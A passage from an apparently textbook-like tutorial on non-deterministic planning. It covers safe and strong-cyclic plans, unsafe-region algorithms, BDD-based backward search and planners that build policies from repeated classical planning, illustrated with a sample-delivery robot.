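6. How many tries can the agent afford? With an independent chance p per try, k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Use a cautious value of p, and treat the result as too optimistic if the failures may share a cause.
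7. Does the goal depend on a particular sequence of outcomes? If so, state-action fairness may not be enough, and the modeller needs a reason to believe in stochastic fairness.
8. When should the agent stop? If ordinary bad luck would rarely last for 20 pushes, the robot should stop after 20 and call the porter. The policy then needs a counter in the state.

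## Never entering a bad state

A strong or strong-cyclic plan guarantees that the agent will reach the goal, but the agent may do harm on the way. Such a plan can't lead into a dead end, because the goal can't be reached from there, but it can pass through a bad state if the agent can still reach the goal afterward.

Suppose the robot can also hurry through the open door. It then either reaches lab B or trips and spills the sample. If it spills the sample, it goes back to lab L for a new one. It can also wait in L. There is no porter. Its owner declares two states bad: X, where the robot is broken, and S, where the sample is on the floor.

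| State | Situation | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | in lab L (start) | stairs | B or X |
| L | in lab L (start) | walk | D |
| L | in lab L (start) | wait | L |
| D | at the shut door | push | O or D |
| O | at the open door | cross | B |
| O | at the open door | hurry | B or S |
| S | sample spilled | restart | L |

B and X each have an idle action that changes nothing.

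The policy "in L, walk; in D, push; in O, hurry; in S, restart" is strong-cyclic. Under the fairness assumption it always gets a sample to B, but it may spill a dozen others first. If the samples are infectious, the owner will not want this plan. A strong plan can also enter a bad state on the way to its goal. In the earlier fire-exit example, the porter policy blocks the exit on every run.

### Deleting the dangerous actions

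An owner who wants both guarantees can first remove from each state every action whose possible results include a bad state, and then look for a strong or strong-cyclic plan with the actions that remain. For the robot, this removes "stairs" in L and "hurry" in O, and the planner finds the pushing policy.

This repair removes no acceptable plan. A plan that never enters a bad state can't use a deleted action in any state it reaches, so it remains available. Conversely, a plan made from the remaining actions can't enter a bad state unless it starts in one.

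Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded FOND*, automate the repair for safety conditions that may also depend on the past. One of their conditions is that a cleaning robot may not leave a room until it has cleaned every dirty tile. They compare three ways of rewriting a task so that an ordinary FOND planner respects such a condition:

- Look ahead: work out what must hold before an action for every outcome to respect the condition, and add this to the action's precondition.
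- Block afterwards: let the violation happen in the model, but allow no action after it and don't accept the violating state as a goal. The violation is then a dead end, which the planner avoids.
- Check at the end: record any violation and require at the goal that there was none.

With a limit of 15 minutes per task, the same planner solved 52 of 56 tasks with blocking, 47 with looking ahead and 31 with the check at the end. Looking ahead usually left the planner with fewer states to examine, but it added so many auxiliary rules that each state took much longer to process. The check at the end did worst because the planner kept exploring states reached after a violation, when it could no longer succeed.

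### Safety without progress

If the task is only to avoid bad states, the robot can succeed by waiting in L forever or by pushing forever at a locked door, without ever delivering anything.

In temporal logic, avoidance is the formula AG ¬bad, which means that no state on any path is bad. In their lecture slides *Principles of AI Planning*, Nebel and Mattmüller (2014) call this kind of objective "maintenance" and present it alongside the formulas for weak, strong and strong-cyclic plans. The formula has no F ("finally") operator, so it doesn't require the plan to reach a goal.

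Doing nothing isn't always safe. Nebel and Mattmüller give the example of an animal that moves between a river and a pasture separated by a desert. Its thirst grows when it is away from the river, and its hunger grows when it is away from the pasture. It dies if either exceeds 2, so it has to keep travelling back and forth. Reasoning backward from death gives rules for when it must move. In the desert with thirst at 2, it must go to the river. On the pasture with thirst at 1, it must already set off into the desert. If it is in the desert with hunger and thirst both at 2, it would need to go to the river and the pasture at once, so it will die whatever it does.

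### The unsafe region

That animal is still alive, so its state is not bad, but it is unsafe. The unsafe region U contains every state from which no policy can guarantee that the agent avoids the bad states. It includes the bad states themselves. With A(s) for the set of actions available in s, one can compute it in rounds:

U₀ = the bad states

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ ∪ { s : γ(s, a) ∩ Uᵢ ≠ ∅ for every a ∈ A(s) }

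A single outcome in the region rules out an action, but a state joins the region only when all of its actions are ruled out. There are finitely many states, so eventually a round adds nothing, and the region is then U. Nebel and Mattmüller compute the complement of U by starting with all the states that are not bad and discarding some in each round. The states left after i rounds are those from which the agent can be sure to survive its next i actions.

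For the robot, U contains only X and S, because L, D and O each have an action that avoids both. Suppose the door swings shut too quickly for the robot to cross at normal speed, so "hurry" is its only action in O. O then joins U because hurrying may spill the sample. D joins next because a push may open the door, which leads to O. L stays out of U because the robot can wait there. Without "wait", L would join too, since the stairs may break the robot and the corridor leads to D.

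With the fast door, D is unsafe but not a dead end, because with luck the robot could still hurry through to B. L is safe, but no acceptable plan leads from it to the goal. Once the owner deletes "stairs" and "hurry", the robot cannot reach B. A planner that has to reach the goal would report no solution, while one that only has to avoid bad states would have the robot wait.

The region also matters for an agent that chooses its actions one at a time, without a complete plan. If only "stairs" and "hurry" are deleted, such a robot could walk to the door, push it open and have no permitted action left. Preventing this requires deleting every action that may lead into U, which here includes "walk".

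A planner needn't compute the region in advance. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) shows how a classical planner can learn during its search which states necessarily lead into a forbidden condition.

### Safety as a number

Schmalz and Jain express safety as a value that is 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. The value of a policy π in state s is

V^π(s) is 1 if s is a fail state (a bad state), and otherwise it is the maximum of V^π(s′) over all s′ ∈ γ(s, π(s)).

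The maximum makes this a worst-case measure, since a single path to a fail state gives the value 1. The optimal value V\*(s) is the lowest that any policy achieves, so V\*(s) = 1 exactly when s is in the unsafe region. To compute it, one starts with 1 for fail states and 0 for all others, and repeatedly updates every state that is not a fail state:

V(s) ← min over a ∈ A(s) of max over s′ ∈ γ(s, a) of V(s′)

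The starting values matter because of loops. For the policy of waiting in L, the definition only requires that V(L) = V(L), which both 0 and 1 satisfy. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the equations can therefore have several solutions. It shows that the smallest is correct and that updates starting from 0 converge to it.

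Once V\* is known, a safe policy can take any action whose possible results all have value 0, even if the agent ends up going in circles. A plan that has to reach a goal needs more care, because actions that are each harmless can together form a loop with no way out.

If g is the imaginary goal described earlier, which lets a strong-cyclic planner solve avoidance tasks, the new transitions are

γ′(s, a) = γ(s, a) ∪ {g} if s is not a fail state, and γ′(s, a) = {s} if it is.

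In the robot's task, "wait" in L now leads to L or g. Under fairness, a robot that keeps waiting must eventually reach g, so the planner accepts waiting as a solution. Waiting is correct for avoidance, although the robot never arrives anywhere.

### Spreading unsafety backward

Schmalz and Jain compare three algorithms that work on the avoidance task directly. The simplest, Prop-U, computes the unsafe region without going through all the states in every round. It keeps a list of unsafe states to process, starting with the fail states. It takes a state off the list and marks every action that may lead to that state as unsafe. Once all of a state's actions are marked, that state is unsafe too and goes on the list.

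With the fast door, the algorithm runs as follows:

| State processed | Action marked | Newly unsafe state | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | stairs in L | none; L still has "walk" and "wait" | S |
| S | hurry in O | O | O |
| O | push in D | D | D |
| D | walk in L | none; L still has "wait" | empty |

The list is empty and L has not joined the region, so a safe policy exists from L.

Each unsafe state goes on the list once, so the algorithm follows each transition at most once and runs in time linear in the number of transitions. The method comes from game theory, where one player tries to force the play into certain positions. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) calls the set of positions from which a player can force this an attractor, and also gives a linear running time for computing it.

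Linear time helps little when the number of states is huge. Schmalz and Jain's test problems have up to 80 integer variables, with values up to 70, and a short condition on a few of them can describe an enormous number of fail states. Prop-U ran out of memory while listing the fail states, before it had processed any. Schmalz and Jain also tried storing them as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), the compact graphs mentioned earlier. The fail states then fitted into memory, but the diagrams became too large after a few steps backward.

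### Searching from the state in question

Often one needs to know only whether a particular state is safe. Jain and colleagues developed TarjanSafe for this purpose, to help test learned policies. It searches forward from the state and goes as deep as it can before trying alternatives:

1. Choose an action and examine each of its possible results in the same way.
2. If one of them is unsafe, reject the action and try the next. If no action is left, label the state unsafe.
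3. If a result is already on the path under examination, don't examine it again. The agent has closed a loop, which is acceptable as long as the loop turns out to contain nothing unsafe.
4. Label a state safe only when its safety no longer depends on an earlier state that is still under examination.

If the algorithm happens to try the right actions first, it visits only the states of one small safe policy. From L, for example, it would finish at once if it tried "wait" first.

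The delay in step 4 can greatly increase the running time. Schmalz and Jain construct a task with d layers of two states each, between a first and a last state. The single action in each state leads to either state of the next layer, and the last state leads back to the first. There are no fail states, so every state is safe. But all the states lie on loops through the first one, so TarjanSafe can't label any of them safe until it has finished, and it explores the same states again along every path. With 30 layers, the task has 62 states and more than a billion paths.

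Schmalz and Jain give the worst-case running time as at least 2ᵐ, where m is the number of actions, counted separately for each state. Their construction has 2d + 2 actions and 2ᵈ paths, so it proves only growth of about 2 to the power m/2, which is still exponential.

Their own algorithm, iPI (improved policy iteration), avoids the repeated work by making several passes. In each pass it searches forward from the start and tries each state's actions in a fixed order, keeping the first action with no result known to be unsafe. If every action has such a result, it permanently marks the state unsafe. It provisionally accepts any state it has already seen in the same pass.

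The algorithm may accept a state that relies on another state it later marks unsafe, so it makes another pass with the new marks. With the fast door, the first pass marks O and D unsafe and chooses waiting in L. The second pass marks no new states, which confirms that waiting is safe.

Each pass expands a state at most once, and each pass that has to be repeated marks at least one more state. If there are n states and no action has more than b outcomes, the total work is at most proportional to b·m·n.

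| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | number of fail states | b·m |
| TarjanSafe | size of the smallest safe policy | exponential |
| iPI | size of the smallest safe policy | b·m·n |

Taken literally, the pseudocode for iPI in Schmalz and Jain's technical report may never stop. It calls for another pass whenever the search has met any unsafe state, including one marked earlier, so if the robot's first choice in L is "stairs", every pass would meet X again. An implementation can avoid this by stopping when a pass adds no new marks.

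### What the experiments found

Jain and colleagues had already tested TarjanSafe against general methods for decision problems with uncertain outcomes. Repeatedly updating V over all states almost always ran out of memory. TarjanSafe was the most effective method overall, although LRTDP did slightly better on the hardest proofs that a state is unsafe.

Schmalz and Jain then compared TarjanSafe with iPI on larger versions of the same problems. These include stacking blocks, delivering packages, balancing a pendulum, and driving a truck that must not pass the end of its road. For each problem, they trained a small neural network to choose actions, took states the network could reach, and used both algorithms to check whether those states were safe. Each run was limited to 12 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes.

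iPI solved almost every problem within a second, and over all the problems together there was no significant difference between the two algorithms. Both often found a short loop that avoided the fail states, or proved a state unsafe without searching far. They tried iPI with three action orders: the order in the model, the neural network's preferences, and a random order. The order in the model was fastest, mainly because it took no time to produce.

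The algorithms differed on a new problem based on the game Flappy Bird. A bird moves up or down past fixed obstacles, and each move may also carry it to the right. At the right edge it returns to the left, so a safe policy has to keep it flying forever. When the state being checked was safe, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. When the state was unsafe, they performed about equally, because TarjanSafe could prove it unsafe without trying every path.

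Schmalz and Jain modelled Flappy Bird on their layered example, so the game confirms that the worst case can occur in a plausible task, but not that it is common. The case for iPI is that it adds almost no overhead on the other problems and protects against an exponential search on Flappy Bird. Schmalz and Jain call iPI the best current algorithm for deciding safety in their framework. They did not test it against goal-reaching planners that use the imaginary goal, partly because those planners require a different modelling language.

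## Computing a plan backward over sets of states

A state is covered if some plan guarantees reaching the goal from it. Goal states are covered from the outset, and any other state becomes covered once it has an action whose possible outcomes are all covered states. A planner can therefore find a strong plan by starting with the set of goal states and adding covered states until the set includes the start state.

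### Growing a strong plan from the goal

Cimatti and colleagues built this method into a planner called MBP, and Nau (2012), in *Planning Based on Model Checking*, traces it on small examples. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows, with C for the covered states, A(s) for the actions available in s, and π for the policy:

```
C ← goal states
π ← empty policy
while the start is not in C:
    New ← { (s, a) : s ∉ C, a ∈ A(s), γ(s, a) ⊆ C }
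    if New is empty: report that no strong plan exists
    for each state s in New: add one of its pairs (s, a) to π
    add the states in New to C
return π
```

In the original example, the robot can take the stairs or walk in L, push in D, and cross in O. The variant adds the porter in D.

| Round | Added with the porter | C with the porter | Added without the porter | C without the porter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
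| 0 | | B | | B |
| 1 | cross in O | B, O | cross in O | B, O |
| 2 | porter in D | B, O, D | nothing, so stop | B, O |
| 3 | walk in L | B, O, D, L | | |

With the porter, the method produces the porter policy. Without him, it stops after covering O. Pushing may leave the robot in D, so "push" could cover D only if D were already covered. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *AI Planning*, give an example with the same structure, in which a coconut may or may not break on each hit.

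The condition s ∉ C ensures that each state keeps the action that first brought it into C. Without it, the planner could replace "porter" with "push" once D is covered, because both results of "push" would then lie in C. The robot could then push forever.

The policy is correct because the robot reaches the goal within i actions from any state added in round i, whatever the outcomes. The policy's action in such a state leads only to goal states or states added in earlier rounds, so each action brings the robot at least one round closer to the goal.

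Suppose the method stops before it covers the start. Every action available outside C then has at least one outcome outside C, since otherwise the method would have added that action's state to C. An adversary who chooses the outcomes can therefore keep the agent outside C forever, so it never reaches a goal state, because all the goal states are in C. Even a policy with memory can't guarantee success, so the method is correct when it reports that no strong plan exists. The method always stops, because each round adds at least one state and there are finitely many.

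The plan also minimizes the number of actions needed to reach the goal in the worst case. Each round adds every state that qualifies, so a state enters in round i exactly when i is the smallest number of actions that guarantees reaching the goal.

The set C can be useful even if it doesn't include the start. In *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, Jensen and Veloso model a soccer team that has the ball. No strong plan exists when an opponent is already in the goal area, but C contains every position from which the team is sure to score.

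For a weak plan, only one outcome of an action has to be covered, so the condition γ(s, a) ⊆ C becomes γ(s, a) ∩ C ≠ ∅. The robot's start state is then added to C in the first round, because one outcome of taking the stairs is already in C.

### Shrinking to a strong-cyclic plan

The strong rule excludes every loop, while the weak rule also admits the stairs. To find a strong-cyclic plan, the method that Nau describes works in the other direction. It begins with every possible pair of a state and an action and removes those that no strong-cyclic plan could use:

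```
P ← { (s, a) : s is not a goal state, a ∈ A(s) }
repeat:
    1. remove every pair with an outcome that is neither
       a goal state nor a state that has a pair in P
    2. R ← goal states
       while some (s, a) in P has s ∉ R and an outcome in R: add s to R
       remove every pair with no outcome in R
until P no longer changes
if the start is not a goal state and has no pair in P:
    report that no strong-cyclic plan exists

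R ← goal states;  π ← empty policy
while some (s, a) in P has s ∉ R and an outcome in R:
    add (s, a) to π and add s to R
return π
```

Step 1 removes actions that may take the agent somewhere it has no usable action. Step 2 removes actions after which the goal is out of reach. The steps have to alternate, because each can create work for the other. This shows up in the robot example if the broken robot has an idle action that leaves it in X:

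| Pass | Step | Removed | Pairs left without the porter |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | L stairs, L walk, D push, O cross, X idle |
| 1 | 1 | nothing | the same |
| 1 | 2 | X idle | L stairs, L walk, D push, O cross |
| 2 | 1 | L stairs | L walk, D push, O cross |
| 2 | 2 | nothing | the same |
| 3 | both | nothing | the same, so stop |

The last part of the procedure adds O, D and L, in that order, and returns the pushing policy. In the porter variant, every row also contains the pair "D porter", which neither step removes.

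The last part is necessary because the remaining pairs can still form a loop that never reaches the goal. Suppose the robot could also walk back from D to L. Both steps would keep that pair, since L has a usable action and a route to the goal. But a policy of walking to the door and back would never deliver the sample. Building outward from the goal prevents this because D joins R through "push" (or "porter") before L does, so the policy never includes walking back.

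The resulting plan meets both requirements for a strong-cyclic plan. Every outcome of every chosen action is either a goal state or a state with an instruction. Each chosen action also has at least one outcome that joined R earlier, so a path to the goal exists from every state in the plan.

If a strong-cyclic plan exists, the method keeps every pair that an agent following it might use. All of these pairs are in P at the beginning. Step 1 can't be the first to remove one, because all their outcomes are goal states or states where the plan has a pair. Step 2 can't be the first either, because the plan's own pairs provide a path to the goal. So if the start has lost all its pairs, there was no plan. For example, if the robot could not choose "walk", step 1 of the second pass would remove the last pair in L and the planner would report failure.

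In the porter variant, the procedure may choose either "push" or "porter" in D, because both have an outcome in O. It can therefore return a plan with a loop even though a strong plan exists. An earlier procedure, which Cimatti and colleagues published in 1998, avoids this. It grows a set from the goal, adding states under the strong rule until no more qualify. It then adds states under the weak rule, removes those that may lead outside the set, and tries the strong rule again.

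Preferring strong plans can be a disadvantage too. In an example by Jensen and Veloso, a strong plan takes n steps along a chain of states, while a strong-cyclic plan might finish in one step but might also loop forever. The earlier procedure always returns the n-step plan, even if n is a thousand and the strong-cyclic plan would nearly always finish in one step.

### Storing sets as decision diagrams

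Both methods work on whole sets of states, which may be too large to list. A planner can instead describe a set by a formula and store the formula as a binary decision diagram (BDD).

Suppose a building has two doors. Let uᵢ mean that door i is unlocked and cᵢ that the passage behind it is clear. The robot can get through if

(u₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (u₂ ∧ c₂).

Seven of the 16 combinations of values satisfy this formula. Its BDD has four nodes, each of which tests one variable:

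| Node | Variable tested | If true, go to | If false, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | c₁ | "yes" | node 3 |
| 3 | u₂ | node 4 | "no" |
| 4 | c₂ | "yes" | "no" |

A planner checks whether a state is in the set by starting at node 1 and following the arrows to "yes" or "no". Nodes 1 and 2 share node 3, because the question about the second door is the same whichever way the first has failed. A BDD merges all such duplicates and leaves out any test whose two answers lead to the same node. If the order of the variables is fixed, every set has exactly one such diagram, so the planner can tell that a round has added nothing by checking that the diagram is unchanged.

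The order of the variables has a large effect on the diagram's size. Jensen and Veloso illustrate this with the same kind of formula for three pairs of variables. If each u is next to its c, the diagram has two nodes per door. If all the u's come first, the diagram needs a separate path for each combination of locked and unlocked doors before it reaches any of the passages, which takes 2(2ⁿ − 1) nodes for n doors. With 20 doors, the first order needs 40 nodes and the second more than two million.

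### Computing one round on a diagram

The planner also stores the actions as a formula, T, which is true for a state, an action and a next state if the action can lead from the first state to the second. Take just the last part of the robot's route, without the porter. Let o mean that the door is open and b that the robot is in lab B; otherwise it is at the door. Primed variables describe the next state. Then

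T = (push ∧ ¬o ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬b′) ∨ (cross ∧ o ∧ ¬b ∧ o′ ∧ b′).

The formula expresses the uncertain outcome of "push" by leaving o′ out of the part for that action, so the door may be open or shut afterward.

After the first round, the robot is covered if it is in B or the door is open, so C is b ∨ o. The second round takes three steps:

1. Find the pairs that may lead into C. The planner combines T with b′ ∨ o′ and asks for which states and actions some values of b′ and o′ make the result true. The answer is (push ∧ ¬o ∧ ¬b) ∨ (cross ∧ o ∧ ¬b).
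2. Find the pairs that may lead outside C, by combining T with ¬b′ ∧ ¬o′ in the same way. The answer is push ∧ ¬o ∧ ¬b.
3. Remove the second set from the first. What remains is cross ∧ o ∧ ¬b, whose states C already contains, so the method stops.

Step 1 gives the weak preimage of C, and all three steps give the strong preimage. The planner computes both without listing individual states. To remove b′, it sets b′ to true in one copy of the diagram and to false in another, then joins the two copies with "or". Joining two diagrams takes time at most proportional to the product of their node counts.

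T can be a very large diagram, so planners often split it into several parts joined by "and". A next-state variable that occurs in only one part can be eliminated as soon as the planner has processed that part, which keeps the intermediate diagrams smaller. Too many parts slow the calculation, because each one needs its own operations.

### MBP, UMOP and Gamer

The technique comes from symbolic model checking, which verifies hardware and software designs by exploring sets of their possible states. MBP was built on the model checker NuSMV. *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System* (2011) describes MBP's plans as state-action tables. In *MBP*, Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues write that the planner also handles partial or no observation and goals that concern the order of events.

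In 1987 Schoppers proposed plans of this type, called universal plans, which prescribe an action for every situation that might arise. Ginsberg objected two years later that their size could grow exponentially with the number of variables. BDDs often avoid this growth when a task has a regular structure, but they can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

Jensen and Veloso's planner UMOP (Universal Multi-agent OBDD-based Planner) also models agents it can't control. Its version of T includes every transition that some combination of their moves would produce, so their choices become additional outcomes of the planner's own actions.

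One of its test tasks is a power plant in which heat exchangers and turbines can fail at any time. All of them might fail at once, which no plan can prevent, so neither a strong nor a strong-cyclic plan exists. UMOP's optimistic algorithm, which uses the weak rule in every round, found a plan after one round. Under this plan, the operators shut down whatever has failed and match production to demand. The task has 2²⁴ states, almost 17 million, and the plan fits into a diagram of 37,619 nodes.

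Kissmann and Edelkamp later developed Gamer, another planner for uncertain outcomes that uses BDDs.

### When the diagrams get too large

With n yes-or-no variables there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states. There are far fewer small diagrams than that, so most sets have no small diagram under any variable order. BDDs work in planning because the sets that occur there tend to have a simple description.

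Some sets have a small diagram if the variables are in the right order, but finding the best order is itself a hard problem. Jensen and Veloso recommend putting related variables next to each other, and UMOP also rearranges them while planning. This doesn't always help. The soccer task took exponentially longer as the number of players grew, because every extra player multiplied both the states and the combinations of moves. Schmalz and Jain's diagrams of unsafe states also grew too large.

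Compact diagrams don't reduce the number of rounds either. In one of MBP's test tasks, an agent walks along a beam and has to start again whenever it falls off. Planning for a beam with 4,096 positions takes thousands of rounds, because each round extends the plan by only one step.

Working backward can also waste effort on states that the agent will never visit. A robot that starts in lab L doesn't need instructions for the other floors of the building, but the basic method produces them for any floor from which the robot could reach lab B.

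### Working backward from conditions

A planner can also represent a set of states by a partial state, which gives values to some variables and leaves the rest unspecified. For example, "position = door, door = open" represents every state with those two values, regardless of the time of day or whether the lights are on.

Moving such a condition backward through an action is called regression. Suppose a condition φ has to hold after outcome o of action a. If o contradicts φ, this is impossible. Otherwise, the action's precondition must hold beforehand, together with every part of φ that o doesn't bring about. For the goal "position = B" and the action "cross", the outcome brings about the whole goal, so only the precondition, "position = door, door = open", must hold beforehand.

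To guarantee success, the planner has to regress a covered condition through each outcome of the action and combine the results, because regression through one outcome shows only how success is possible.

*Directed Fixed-Point Regression-Based Planning for Non-Deterministic Domains* (Ramírez and Sardina, 2014) presents a family of regression-based algorithms that includes the planner GRENDEL. These algorithms work with sets of states, as MBP does, but use the task's start and goal to decide where to work next, so they can concentrate on conditions that seem relevant to the agent's actual situation. Ramírez and Sardina report promising results on tasks where an efficient plan and a robust plan are likely to differ.

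### FONDANT: storing only the minimal states

The planner FONDANT, which Aminof and colleagues presented in 2026, computes the strong region, the set of all states from which a strong plan exists. It represents each state as the set of facts that are true in it. Preconditions and goals can require facts to be true but not false, so if an action needs the door to be shut, "shut" must be a fact of its own.

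Under this convention, the strong region is upward-closed, meaning that if it contains a state, it also contains every state that has the same facts and more. Let s′ contain all the facts in s and perhaps others. If s is a goal state, so is s′. Any action available in s is also available in s′, and each of its outcomes from s′ contains all the facts in the corresponding outcome from s. So if an action brought s into the covered states in some round, the same action brings in s′ by that round at the latest.

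The planner then only has to store the region's minimal states, which are those that stop belonging to the region if any fact is removed. These states form an antichain, meaning that none contains another.

FONDANT starts with the goal facts as its only stored state and adds one state at a time. To make a candidate, it picks an action with outcomes 1 to K and chooses a stored state bₖ for each outcome. The candidate is

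Pre(a) ∪ (b₁ \ add₁) ∪ … ∪ (b_K \ add_K),

where addₖ contains the facts that outcome k makes true. No outcome may delete a fact from its bₖ. Each outcome must also add at least one fact in its bₖ, since otherwise the candidate would contain all of bₖ and would already be covered.

In the porter variant, let the start be {in L} and the goal {in B}. Walking replaces "in L" with "at door". The porter needs "at door" and adds "open". Crossing needs "at door" and "open" and replaces "at door" with "in B". FONDANT can then proceed as follows:

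| Rank | State added | Action | Minimal states afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {in B} | none needed | {in B} |
| 1 | {at door, open} | cross | {in B}, {at door, open} |
| 2 | {at door} | porter | {in B}, {at door} |
| 3 | {in L} | walk | {in B}, {at door}, {in L} |

"Push" never produces a candidate, because one of its outcomes adds nothing. After the last row, the start is covered and the planner stops.

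Each row is a ranked instruction ⟨x, a, r⟩, which applies to every state that contains x. If several instructions apply, the robot follows the one with the lowest rank. When the door is open, both "cross" and "porter" apply, and the robot crosses because "cross" has rank 1 and "porter" has rank 2. FONDANT keeps the instruction for {at door, open}, even though that state is no longer minimal, because without it the robot would stand at an open door and keep asking the porter to open it.

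The rank is also an upper bound on the number of actions the robot still needs to reach the goal, because every outcome of an instruction with rank r leads to a state where an instruction with a lower rank applies.

Adding irrelevant facts to the model enlarges the strong region but doesn't change the table. With 20 more facts about lights and furniture, the region would contain more than 14 million combinations of facts. Many of those combinations are impossible, such as those that put a robot in two rooms at once. FONDANT looks for groups of facts that can't all be true together and discards any candidate that contains such a group.

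FONDANT first adds candidates whose facts are easy to achieve from the start, so that it covers the start sooner. The order doesn't affect the final region. If it runs out of candidates before covering the start, no strong plan exists, and the stored states are a certificate that another program can check. FONDANT then repeats the calculation under the weak rule and combines the results in a best-effort policy, which follows a strong plan wherever one exists and a weak plan elsewhere. It doesn't look for strong-cyclic plans, so without the porter it would send the robot up the stairs or to the door without distinguishing between them.

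The number of minimal states can also become very large. If the robot succeeds exactly when it holds at least 10 of 20 keys, every choice of 10 keys is a minimal state, so there are 184,756 of them. A BDD for the same region needs only 110 nodes, because its nodes only need to record the number of keys held. In the example with 20 doors, however, the region has just 20 minimal states, one for each door, but a BDD with a badly chosen variable order has two million nodes.

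## Building a plan by repeated classical planning

The backward methods spend much of their computation on states the agent may never visit. A planner can avoid this by starting from the initial state and planning only for states its policy could reach. Several FOND planners do so by calling a classical planner repeatedly. Classical planners can't handle uncertain outcomes, but many are very fast.

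To use a classical planner, the algorithm first determinizes the task by replacing each uncertain action with one deterministic action per outcome, all with the same precondition. In the robot's task without the porter, "stairs" becomes "stairs-arrive", which leads from L to B, and "stairs-fall", which leads from L to X. "Push" becomes "push-open" and "push-stuck". "Walk" and "cross" have only one outcome each, so they don't change.

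In the determinized task, the agent can in effect choose the outcome of each action. A classical plan for this task is therefore a weak plan for the original one. Conversely, any weak plan contains a sequence of actions and favorable outcomes that a classical planner could find. If a planner that is guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists finds none from some state, that state is a dead end.

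The planners described here keep all the outcomes of each action. Keeping just one would make the task smaller, but if a planner kept "push-stuck" and dropped "push-open", the robot would never get through the door.

### From one lucky plan to a policy

A classical plan covers only the outcomes it hopes for. The planner then looks for outcomes that would take the agent somewhere without an instruction, and plans again from there. With π for the policy and F for a set of forbidden pairs of a state and an action, a correct version of the loop is:

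```
π ← empty policy;  F ← empty set
while π can lead from the start to a non-goal state it doesn't cover:
    s ← one such state
    look for a classical plan from s to the goal that uses no pair in F
    if there is one:
        copy its actions into π, replacing older instructions,
        up to the first state from which π already has a path to the goal
    else if s is the start:
        report that no strong-cyclic plan exists
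    else:
        add to F every pair (s′, a) with s ∈ γ(s′, a)
        remove those pairs from π
return π
```

For the robot, the loop needs three calls to the classical planner:

| Call | Uncovered state | Classical plan | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | stairs-arrive | add: in L, stairs |
| 2 | X | none | forbid "stairs" in L and remove it |
| 3 | L | walk, push-open, cross | add: in L, walk; in D, push; in O, cross |

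After the third call, the only outcome the classical plan does not cover is the failed push. That push leaves the robot in D, which already has an instruction, so the loop ends and returns the pushing policy. If "walk" were unavailable, the third call would fail, and because L is the start, the planner would report that no strong-cyclic plan exists.

### Why the result is a strong-cyclic plan

*Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) gives three conditions under which a collection of classical plans forms a strong-cyclic plan. In this collection, each covered state has its own classical plan, and goal states have the empty plan.

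- Start: the initial state has a plan.
- Consistency: if the plan for s begins with b, and b leads to s′, then the plan for s′ is the rest of the plan for s.
- Closure: if the plan for s begins with b, then every state that the uncertain action behind b could produce has a plan.

In each state, the policy takes the uncertain action behind the first step of that state's plan. The start and closure conditions ensure that the agent has a plan in every state it can reach. Consistency ensures that each lucky outcome leaves the agent with the same plan without its first step, so a run of lucky outcomes leads to the goal. A path to the goal therefore exists from every reachable state, as a strong-cyclic plan requires.

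Forbidding actions doesn't rule out any strong-cyclic plan. A state is unsolvable if no strong-cyclic plan exists from it. Every dead end is unsolvable, and an action that may lead to an unsolvable state can't be part of a strong-cyclic plan. If no classical plan from a state avoids such actions, that state is unsolvable too, even if the agent could reach the goal from it by luck. There are finitely many state-action pairs to forbid, so the loop eventually finds a strong-cyclic plan or shows that none exists.

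### NDP and a mistake in its loop

*Using Classical Planners to Solve Nondeterministic Planning Problems* (Kuter, Nau and colleagues, 2008) introduced this loop in a planner called NDP. NDP works with any classical planner, without changes to that planner's code, and the paper tests it with four.

Six years later, Alford, Kuter and colleagues (2014) showed in *Plan aggregation for strong cyclic planning in nondeterministic domains* that the published version of NDP could return a policy that never reaches the goal. The group included three of NDP's four inventors. The original experiments couldn't reveal the mistake because the inventors had never implemented the part of NDP that deals with unsolvable states, and their test tasks contained no such states.

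A small change to the robot's building produces the same error as in their example. Suppose the stairs start at a landing W, and the robot can move between L and W.

1. The first classical plan is to go to W and take the stairs successfully.
2. The fall leads to X, which has no plan, so NDP forbids "stairs" in W.
3. W now needs a new plan. The classical planner returns "go back to L, walk, push-open, cross".
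4. NDP adds instructions only for states that have none. L still has the instruction "go to W", so NDP keeps it.

The robot now goes back and forth between L and W forever. Every state it reaches has an instruction, so NDP accepts the policy. The consistency condition fails, because the plan for W continues from L with "walk", while the policy sends the robot back to W.

The corrected planner, NDP2, replaces the older instruction in L. It also forbids actions in a way that keeps the task description smaller. NDP rewrote an action's precondition to exclude one exact state, which could make the description exponentially larger. NDP2 instead adds a temporary fact to the starting state of each call, which blocks the forbidden actions for the first step only. It then checks the rest of the plan itself and calls the classical planner again from the point where the plan first goes wrong.

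Actions with many outcomes are another difficulty. In one test domain, a child may open or close any of seven doors after each of the robot's actions, so every action has 2⁷ = 128 outcomes. Without a remedy, NDP2 had to call the classical planner about 128 times for each step of its first weak plan.

To remedy this, Kuter and colleagues let one abstract state represent both an open and a shut door. The planner splits it into two cases only when the robot needs to use that door. Alford and colleagues refined this by combining the split with the action that needs it, and NDP2 then made fewer than two calls per step of the first plan.

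### FIP and the shortest way back

After an unlucky outcome, NDP makes a new plan all the way to the goal, which is often unnecessary. If a robot building a tower of 20 blocks drops the third one, it only has to pick that block up again to continue with its old plan.

FIP, a planner from 2011, therefore first looks for a way back to the state the lucky outcome would have produced, and plans for the original goal only if that fails. It also ends a search as soon as it reaches a state that the policy already covers. When it reaches a dead end, it backtracks through its changes to the policy and tries another weak plan.

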